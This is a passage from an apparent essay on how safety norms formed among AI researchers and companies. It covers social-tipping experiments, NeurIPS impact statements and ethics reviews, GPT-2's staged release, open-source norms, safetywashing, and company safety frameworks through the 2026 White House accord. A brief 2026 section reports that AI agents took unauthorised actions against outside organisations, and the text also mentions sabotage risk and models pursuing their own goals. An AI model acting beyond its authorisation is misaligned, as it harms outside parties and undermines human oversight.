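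All these answers concern hypothetical decisions, whereas *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) evaluated what developers actually built. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The experimenters randomly varied the engineers' incentives, their training data, and whether they received reminders or technical advice about bias, then examined 8.2 million predictions.

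In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions made by engineers' programs. Unexpectedly, a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they received it. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote fairer programs. So the materials engineers were given seem to have mattered more than who the engineers were. Developers may likewise take more care over dangerous systems if somebody gives them good tests to run. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers can measure bias in a prediction right away, and each engineer in the experiment completed only one assignment.

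### The 25% tipping point

Persuading individuals may achieve little if each then waits for the others to act first, as in Granovetter's threshold model. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a determined minority must be to change what a whole group does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both partners earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they differed. Participants saw only their partner's choice, but every group soon settled on a single name.

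Then the experimenters' accomplices in each group began typing a different name and kept using it throughout. In five groups, the accomplices made up less than a quarter of the members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more accomplice than the one that failed.

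The model that Centola and colleagues tested explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember the last 12 names they encountered and use the most common one. If 15% of the group always types the new name, the chance that a given person has seen it in most of those encounters is about one in 1,500. If 25% does, the chance is about one in 70. Each person who switches shows the new name to others, so above a certain threshold, people switch to the new name faster than they return to the old one. In large groups with this length of memory, the threshold is about 24%. With a memory of 100 encounters it would be about 40%, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure.

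The tipping point doesn't apply directly to opinion surveys of AI researchers, because the accomplices in the experiment typed the new name every time, whatever it cost them. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. That is nearly three times the tipping point, but they had only stated an opinion.

The names were also equally good. Once most of a group had switched, anyone who kept the old name lost money, so the holdouts had a reason to switch too. A safety rule may still be expensive to follow when everyone else obeys it. Laboratories would then face a prisoner's dilemma, and no minority could get purely self-interested laboratories to adopt the rule by example.

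The Stag Hunt is closer to the naming game. A player who valued matching on the old name twice as much as matching on the new one would switch only if more than two-thirds sure of meeting the new name, the same threshold as for choosing caution in the earlier example. In their *Supplementary Materials*, Centola and colleagues simulated such players and found that a committed minority could still establish the new name. However, each simulated player had an average of 1,000 interactions, and AI companies do not make that many major releases from which to learn about one another.

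Success in the experiment also required less agreement. A group in which 72% adopt a new name has largely changed its convention, and the holdouts do little harm, whereas a rule against open-sourcing a dangerous model fails if even one holdout releases it.

### When going first is expensive

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put 1,020 people into 54 experimental societies, nearly all with 20 members, where breaking with a norm was costly. Members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, so blue became the norm, but over time the payoffs changed until everybody earned more from green. If the two people in a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for a person whose colour few others had chosen, so the first people to choose green paid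 the most.

Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p the largest penalty. People who think their own choice will not influence anyone should switch once the share of others choosing green reaches

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

This tipping threshold is 30% when the benefit is 40% of the penalty, and 43% when the benefit is 14% of the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies with thresholds below 35% would change and that those with thresholds well above 35% would stay blue, even though everyone would be better off with green. Their model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of the societies.

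Everyone in the experiment knew how fast preferences were changing, so pluralistic ignorance could not have sustained the old norm. The penalty for abandoning it first was enough to keep it in place. In one version, participants set the penalties themselves, and they set them so high that harmful norms survived. People who disapprove of a colleague for raising an awkward subject may likewise maintain a silence that none of them wants.

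The people who chose green first tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks. How early people should switch also depends on how much influence they expect to have. When the benefit is 40% of the penalty, people who think their own switch will bring the change forward by one round should wait for only 10% of the others, and those who expect to bring it forward by two rounds should go first. When the benefit is 14% of the penalty, people should go first only if they expect to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. Eminent researchers have another reason to speak first, because they can reasonably expect more influence than doctoral students.

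In one way, the game still makes a safety norm look easier to establish than it is. The cost to players ended once everyone had switched, but a company that delays releases for testing may bear a cost every year.

*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) studied a rule that did require a sacrifice every time. For 28 days, 286 people living in Spain played one round a day in groups of six, with different partners each day. Each received 100 points and chose how many to give up. If the group gave up 300, an average of 50 each, everyone kept their remaining points. If it fell short, everyone lost the rest with a probability of 90% or 60%.

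The experimenters also asked people how much they would contribute under different beliefs about the rest of their group. These are the average answers, in points.

| | Most others think you should give less than 50 | Most others think you should give at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most others give less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most others give at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

This experiment directly tests the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition, and both affected what people did. What people expected others to approve of influenced them more than what they expected others to do, even though nobody lost points for disapproval alone. That is encouraging for open letters and published surveys, which show what people approve of long before there is any conduct to observe. Responses varied a good deal, though, and about a quarter of people gave less when they expected others to give more.

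Higher risk also produced stronger norms. Groups reached the target 75% of the time when the risk was 90%, but only 48% of the time when it was 60%. When the risk rose halfway through, average contributions rose to match almost at once. When it fell, people kept contributing more than others had given earlier at the lower risk, and the difference shrank slowly.

This supports the hope that a late norm can form quickly, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The experimenters announced the risk, nobody could dispute it, and participants saw every day whether they had lost their points. Groups also did worse after a late start. Under the 90% risk, they reached the target 82% of the time if their members had faced that risk from the start, but 67% of the time if their members had first spent two weeks under the lower one.

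Both risks in the game were also far higher than the 10% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or a similar disaster. If the risk were 10% and nobody contributed, each player would keep an average of 90 points, compared with 50 after contributing a fair share. Ignoring a 10% risk would be sensible when only a day's points are at stake. Extinction is a much larger loss, so developers have reason to cooperate at much lower probabilities, but the experiment did not test whether they would.

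### Following developers after a warning

Experiments can separate causes that surveys do not, but no single experiment here measured both AI engineers' work and behavior over time. Cowgill and colleagues examined AI engineers' work on one task, while Szekely and colleagues tracked the behavior of people playing for points over four weeks. Neither experiment followed AI developers for months after a warning to see whether they ran more safety tests, reported more faults or delayed a release.

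A large AI company could run a trial of this kind by asking all its engineers anonymously whether they would approve of a colleague who delayed a launch over a safety concern, and what they thought the others would answer. It could then give the results to half its teams, chosen at random, and count the delays and fault reports in every team over the next year. The informed teams should raise more concerns if pluralistic ignorance was keeping people quiet, but the information should make little difference if the main obstacle was fear of losing to a rival.

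Teams in one company talk to each other, which would make them harder to compare, and a company might not publish a result that embarrassed it. Norms between companies would be even harder to study. Centola and colleagues needed ten separate groups to find a tipping point, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. These companies also watch one another closely, so an experimenter could not change the rules for some and treat the rest as an unaffected control group.

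## Rules tried by AI researchers, conferences and open-source developers

Conferences have run something close to such a trial, although without assigning researchers to groups at random. In 2020 NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where Field found most of his respondents, required authors to write about how their work might affect society. A year later it made this optional, so we can compare what researchers did under each rule.

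### From a required statement to a checklist

In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists described only the benefits of their work, as if doctors wrote about a treatment and never mentioned its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad. Members of the ACM's Future of Computing Academy first published this proposal as a blog post in 2018. Reviewers could start with the next paper they received, without waiting for a conference to change its rules. Hecht and colleagues suggested that, as a first test, reviewers treat any harm that had received significant press coverage as reasonable to discuss. This test favours harms that people can already see.

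Hecht and colleagues went further, proposing that researchers who kept choosing projects that would do more harm than good should find it harder to get jobs, tenure or promotion, though conferences should still publish their work. This would have given researchers a reason to expect disapproval from their colleagues. Hecht and colleagues predicted that some authors would paste in standard wording, but thought even this would be better than silence.

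*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that Krueger co-wrote, quoted the proposal and observed that writing about negative impacts was "not yet the norm" in computer science. That year NeurIPS adopted the written statement but not the consequences for careers. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The organisers told authors they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but their call for papers said they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

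*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports the organisers' figure that about 9% of submissions had no statement. Accepted papers had to include one. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Roughly 10% of the papers opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The organisers had told theorists that they could opt out, but only 25% of theoretical papers did.

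A few authors put much more work into their statements. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model, included a 4,337-word statement covering misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of its authors had worked mainly on those questions. But in a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

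Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Many authors treated greater efficiency as a benefit without saying whom it would help. Some mentioned only benefits, and one statement claimed that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Nanayakkara and colleagues identified eleven types of impact, and loss of human control over AI was not among them. The requirement got researchers to write about consequences but did little to bring the older warnings about AGI into ordinary papers.

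The next year's program chairs replaced the statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question asked whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts, and they could answer no. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the chairs added a page to make room for it.

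After the requirement was dropped, only 32.9% of accepted papers discussed their effects on society, whereas about 90% had made some attempt in 2020. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) reported the 32.9% figure in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, based on a search of the papers for relevant phrases. These discussions now took space from the rest of the paper, which may explain part of the drop, but most authors evidently had not formed a habit they wanted to keep. Still, a third is a large share if Hecht and colleagues were right that papers had almost never considered harm before. The requirement, the guidance and the debate about them may have persuaded a minority.

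Few of the remaining statements offered a remedy. Of 231 that Liu and colleagues read, 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm and 2% described one the authors had used. Authors often left the problem to users, later researchers or their whole subfield. In one paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the researchers wrote that the method had known problems with fairness and privacy but that their own contribution should add no new ones.

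NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist but does not require a section on broader impacts. According to the instructions reproduced in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper without the checklist faces rejection before review, but answering "No" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" on broader impacts and notes that its introduction mentions a benefit and that it does not address any harms. This is honest, and a statistical method may have few harms worth discussing, but an author with a dangerous method could give the same answer.

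*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticizes the checklist as long and tedious, and argues that it makes researchers think of ethics statements as bureaucracy. NeurIPS can reliably make authors fill in a form because it decides which papers to accept, but it has had much less success in making them expect colleagues to object if they ignore a danger.

### What happens after a reviewer objects

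NeurIPS also began letting reviewers flag a paper for ethics specialists to examine. It noted at the time that other conferences on language, computer vision and machine learning (ACL, CVPR, ICLR and EMNLP) had taken similar steps by the end of 2021. Because authors have to answer an objection to their paper, it is closer than a checklist to the disapproval that sustains a norm.

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. Two thirds recommended adding something to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation, and 6% recommended taking something out. One team had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had withdrawn. The team agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because" an earlier paper had. In another case, an ethics reviewer excused authors for using questionable data, saying that the datasets were well established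 and that no single team should have to answer for them. Researchers in both cases judged what was acceptable by what others already did, as Bicchieri's account of norms would predict.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied whether objections had lasting effects by following papers after ICLR turned them down. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those 1,857 papers and confirmed 446 by reading them.

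In 217 of the 446 cases, the later version showed no change related to the objection. In another 153, authors mainly changed how they described or discussed the problem. Authors changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing information that identified people, adding a safety evaluation or restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories and report that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

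One interviewed researcher compared peer review to a "coin flip", which is a reason to try another conference before redoing an experiment. Often only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical problem, so the researchers could reasonably hope that the next reviewers would not mention it. Only three of the 25 researchers invited agreed to an interview, so their opinions illustrate the process but cannot show how common such reasoning is.

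The 17% figure is hard to interpret. It may understate the effect of objections, because authors who abandoned a project over one do not appear among the resubmissions. Some objections may also have been mistaken. The most useful addition would be a comparison with technical criticism, since authors may be almost as slow to redo experiments when a reviewer criticizes their statistics. If so, the problem would be late review in general, not a special indifference to ethics.

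Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review a project's ethics before researchers collect data, and require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit. Disclosure would make it harder to escape an objection by finding new reviewers. It would also carry mistaken objections over to the next submission, so Nishi and colleagues want an independent ethics reviewer to assess each one afresh. Flags at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, but the conference also grew, so the increase does not prove that reviewers have become stricter.

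### The model that OpenAI held back

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing. A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It presented the decision as an experiment and hoped that other laboratories would start to discuss when to publish.

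The reaction was often hostile. Critics pointed out that OpenAI, despite its name, was closing its work to other researchers, who could not check its claims without the model. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech who also worked at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Journalists had seen GPT-2 before most researchers had, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release made the caution look like advertising. This suspicion was understandable, because a company gains attention by calling its own product dangerous. Drexler's warnings had met the same suspicion.

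However, the critics may not have spoken for most researchers, since few of those surveyed by Zhang and colleagues that autumn insisted on always sharing trained models. Many may have accepted OpenAI's decision, or at least the principle behind it, without saying so publicly.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019. It had described its general method, so other people could build the model too. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the largest version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His copy was much weaker than the original, but he also came to think that releasing it would undermine a useful habit of caution before anyone knew whether they would need it. He withheld his work so that others could expect restraint, and such conduct can start a norm.

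Others did not show the same restraint. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released their own model of the same size. They said it had cost about $50,000 in computing time and argued that anyone intending serious harm could do the same. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

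The judgement of these events depends on OpenAI's aim. If the aim was to keep such a model from the public, OpenAI gained about six months, and the danger proved smaller than it had feared. If the aim was to practise, GPT-2 was a good choice because too much or too little caution would do little harm. OpenAI used the time to let outside groups study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. But the false alarm also gave people an example to cite whenever a company later called a model dangerous.

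Withholding did become common among leading companies, but it is doubtful that GPT-2 made it a norm. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet but kept the model. This let it block some harmful uses, but also charge customers and keep the model from competitors. Leahy, who had earlier withheld a model out of caution, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. The group released a series of models starting in 2021, partly so that researchers outside the large companies could study how such systems behave.

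### Who was trying to build AGI

Before a rule against careless work on AGI could reach the people attempting it, someone had to find them. Seth Baum did this in a 2017 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank he had helped to found. He identified 45 active projects, with connections to 30 countries. Just over half were based in the United States, and nearly all the others were in countries allied with it. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Part of the increase came from projects that the first survey had missed, so the actual growth over those three years was less than 60%.

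The surveys compared projects on seven attributes, including size, stated goals, military connections and engagement with safety. In both years most projects showed no visible work on AGI safety. Corporate projects were more likely to show such work and to say that they wanted to benefit humanity, while academic projects more often said that they wanted to advance knowledge. Baum relied on public documents, so the surveys could have missed private safety work or given credit to projects that mentioned safety but did little about it.

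Even so, the absence is informative because these groups had chosen AGI as their goal, so they could not all have thought it impossible or outside their field. Many probably thought their own project was too far from success to be dangerous. A university group with a few researchers could easily have been right to think so.

Loke suggested that the people trying to build AGI might be few enough to govern themselves. Seventy-two projects are few enough to contact individually, and in 2017 the larger ones were all in the United States or allied countries. But most of the projects in the first survey published open-source code, and an agreement among the 72 would not have bound outsiders who downloaded it.

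### The freedom to run a program for any purpose

David Gray Widder, Dawn Nafus and colleagues studied how open-source developers think about the strangers who use their software. In 2022 they published interviews with contributors to a project that made software for deepfakes, realistic videos in which one person's face replaces another's. Filmmakers and satirists can use this software, but so can people who want to put a woman's face into pornography without her consent.

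The licence partly shaped what the contributors felt responsible for. Free software rests on "Freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A developer who accepts this principle cannot add a clause that forbids pornography, because the software would then no longer count as free. Many contributors also saw the software as a neutral tool and believed that deepfakes would spread whatever they did. They therefore took responsibility for writing good code but held users responsible for what they did with it.

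Widder and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from how developers build a system from harm that comes from how people use it. Open-source projects can deal well with harm from how a system is built. If a program works badly on dark skin, anyone can inspect the code, report the fault and propose a correction. Projects have few ways to deal with harmful use. Contributors can refuse to help a user who describes a harmful plan, or ban discussion of such plans from their forum, but that user can keep the program and not mention the plan next time.

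Since 2022 some developers have released models under licences that forbid particular uses, such as harassment or giving medical advice without qualified supervision. These licences make clear what the developers disapprove of, but a developer who never learns who copied a model can hardly enforce them. They also do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which does not allow restrictions on fields of use.

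The websites that host open-source code have more power. In 2019 somebody posted DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude images of women, on GitHub, the largest of these sites. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), GitHub quickly removed it for breaking its rules but did not remove a general face-swapping project. DeepNude had one obvious purpose, so moderators could identify a breach without guessing what each user intended. A ban on living mirror bacteria is easy to apply for a similar reason. Most powerful AI models are more like the face-swapping program, since the same model can help a student and a fraudster.

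The belief that misuse is inevitable is partly correct, as the quick imitation of GPT-2 shows. But it is also convenient for developers, and they can make it true by acting on it. *Prompt2Model* (2023) accompanied a free tool that builds small AI models from written instructions. Citing Widder's study, its ethics statement acknowledges that the tool could help people without technical skills do harm. It concludes that wider access is worth the risk because such people can already use online chatbots. Researchers gave much the same reason in NeurIPS statements when they wrote that their methods added little to what anyone could already do.

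Each developer may be right that its own release adds little harm. Suppose that misusing a technology takes 100 hours of work, and that ten new tools each save ten of those hours. The first developer can point out that misuse still takes 90 hours, and the last that it already took only ten. A community that judges each release only by the harm it adds will find no single release to stop, even though the ten tools together eliminate all 100 hours of work.

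### Openness as a safety norm

Many open-source developers reject the idea that openness and safety conflict. They argue that outsiders can find faults in a model only if they can examine it, and that a company testing its own product has reasons to overlook some of them. Academics with modest budgets also need open models for safety research. If only a few companies control the most capable systems, everyone else has to trust them, and an error or abuse of power at one of them could do great damage. In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a statement making this argument, and more than 1,800 people signed it.

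Openness is a norm among these developers, and they criticise people who break it, as they did OpenAI in 2019. A norm of restraint therefore has to replace an older rule that many developers regard as both scientific and moral. Fermi viewed open publication the same way in 1939.

The safety argument for openness is strongest for faults that somebody can repair. A developer who learns of a weakness in an open program can issue a new version, and most users have a reason to install it. The argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal will keep the old version. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can retrain it to comply. Openness helps defenders only if some of them have the time and skill to look for faults.

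The NeurIPS code of ethics tells researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards that allow controlled use, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. It also tells them to make the information needed to understand their work accessible, including the trained model's weights, so that outsiders can examine it. Researchers can follow both rules by giving trusted inspectors access without publishing everything. But each team decides for itself when a model is risky enough to need safeguards, so two teams that sincerely follow the code could do opposite things.

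### What counts as safety research

AI researchers could also change what they choose to study. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for only about 2% of the AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled over those years, but other AI research also grew quickly. The 6% that Roytburg and Miller found for 2020 to 2025 is higher partly because it includes ethics and covers only leading conferences.

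Even a small share of research counted as safety work can overstate the effort if researchers relabel ordinary work as safety, which critics call "safetywashing". Researchers had more reason to do this once safety work brought grants and prestige, and the two kinds of work are hard to separate. For example, researchers interested in safety helped develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made models more polite and less likely to produce abuse, and also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people.

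Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested part of this charge in 2024. They gave many language models ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. This score correlated closely with the models' results on several popular safety tests, including one of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore improve its results on those tests simply by training a more capable model.

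An improvement on a safety test can be real even when scores closely match general capability, since a model that understands a question better may mislead fewer people. But safety research is supposed to achieve something that ordinary progress would not. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly a safety test is related to general capability, and focus on problems that do not shrink as models improve. Their method cannot catch every case of relabelling, because it examines tests and not people's reasons for choosing a project.

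*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct for safety researchers themselves. Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, argues that they need stricter standards of evidence than other AI researchers because they have to show that a system will not do something even when people or the system itself try to bring it about. The code has eight principles, a scoring guide that conferences, funders and laboratories could use, and four levels of disclosure intended to reconcile openness with the need to protect dangerous information and trade secrets.

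In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on making AI systems safe for five good practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 |
| Meets the standard for openness | 1 |
| Reports results completely | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

Navaie considers the last row the most important and thinks it shows that independent verification cannot be common in this research. But a paper announcing a new result can seldom cite anyone who has already repeated it, so a search for later replications would be a fairer test. He also scored the papers alone, and he calls the results indicative while a larger study with a second scorer is under way.

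Safety researchers may be readier than others to adopt such a code because they already believe in the danger, but Navaie acknowledges that whoever goes first may be at a disadvantage. A team that reports every failed test can look less competent than a rival that reports only its successes, and reviewers may prefer the rival's paper. Conferences could remove this disadvantage by holding all safety papers to the code, but they would have to be willing to reject some for falling short. NeurIPS had declined to reject papers over their impact statements.

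## What companies did as the technology came to look close

When the leading AI companies began writing safety rules for themselves in 2023, few outsiders had any power to stop a model the way a conference can refuse a paper. The rules therefore depended on each company's willingness to follow them once doing so became expensive.

### The first safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's public statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

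A rule like this is easier to check than the 2017 Asilomar principle against cutting corners. If tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a company with such a framework must have filters that catch dangerous requests and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the model. If it releases the model without these protections, anyone who knows the test result can call that a breach.

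At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a limit set in advance. Four more companies signed later. By Williams and Freund's count, only 12 companies had adopted frameworks by early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not kept even the promise to publish one. xAI published a draft by the Paris deadline and said it would finish the framework within three months, but it took six.

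A company can publish a framework without following it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping a similar set of promises to the American government. The average score was slightly above 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies with good security have reasons not to describe it, so these scores may understate what some companies did, but they show how little outsiders could confirm.

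### When the promises came due

Anthropic could follow its framework with little difficulty at first, because its models were well below the levels that required strong safeguards. That changed in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with the stronger protections it had promised. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model.

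Anthropic had also reported some lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Few companies volunteer this kind of information, but Anthropic decided for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it then relaxed the testing deadline it had missed, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

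OpenAI did worse with one of its early promises. In July 2023 it pledged that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team doing this research in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

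### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A cautious developer in the two-developer game faces the same problem. The second was that the old policy gave the company an incentive to deceive itself about whether a model had reached a dangerous level, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

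Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did. It turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. It also promised to publish an assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

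Anthropic replaced its old policy just as the policy was about to become more demanding. On 10 February the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Once a model could do that work, the old policy would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later the company dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, AI that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work, but it was no longer obliged to do it.

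In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself more firmly. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended it to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Readers commenting on a copy of Karnofsky's post on another forum still disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause alone.

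Williams and Freund notice a less obvious change, in where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, it would start with strong safeguards and relax them if its competitors did not have similar ones. Now it will start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them if its competitors do so first, or if it has a clear lead. Two companies that both follow the old rule will keep strong safeguards, but if both follow the new one, each will wait for the other and neither will improve. The companies are equally willing to cooperate in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the starting safeguards do.

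Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also complains that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harm. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the change came on the day news broke that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted use of its models. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because a complete rewrite of the pledge takes longer than a day and Hegseth wanted fewer limits on using Anthropic's models, not on training them.

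Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with it, because they thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report in which a company admitted to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention. The pledge had lasted 29 months without requiring Anthropic to pause, so it was little evidence of what the company would have given up.

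### The summer and autumn of 2026

In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against outside organisations. OpenAI then slowed down somewhat. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares OpenAI's models for release, and the company did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. The framework led OpenAI to add safeguards but not to withhold the model, and two days later the company began releasing Astra to selected customers, with limits on what the model could do.

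In July, AI company employees who wanted more done published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (the frontier means the most capable systems in existence). By mid-August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had compared AI companies to racing drivers who slow down under a yellow flag. Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the drivers have a formal rule and the companies did not. Drivers also know that officials will penalise anyone who overtakes.

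In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and other researchers warned of extinction. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company and called for coordination between companies and between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would match the offer on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, endorsed the essay. If a company is willing to be careful only when its competitors are, it needs their public agreement, though most of them had so far agreed only in words.

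On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of Astra's successor over safety concerns. The next day President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of protection the companies accepted. They would monitor models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of each company's board review the results.

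The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The companies had not said what an outside auditor would have to find before they stopped a release.

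### What lasted after October

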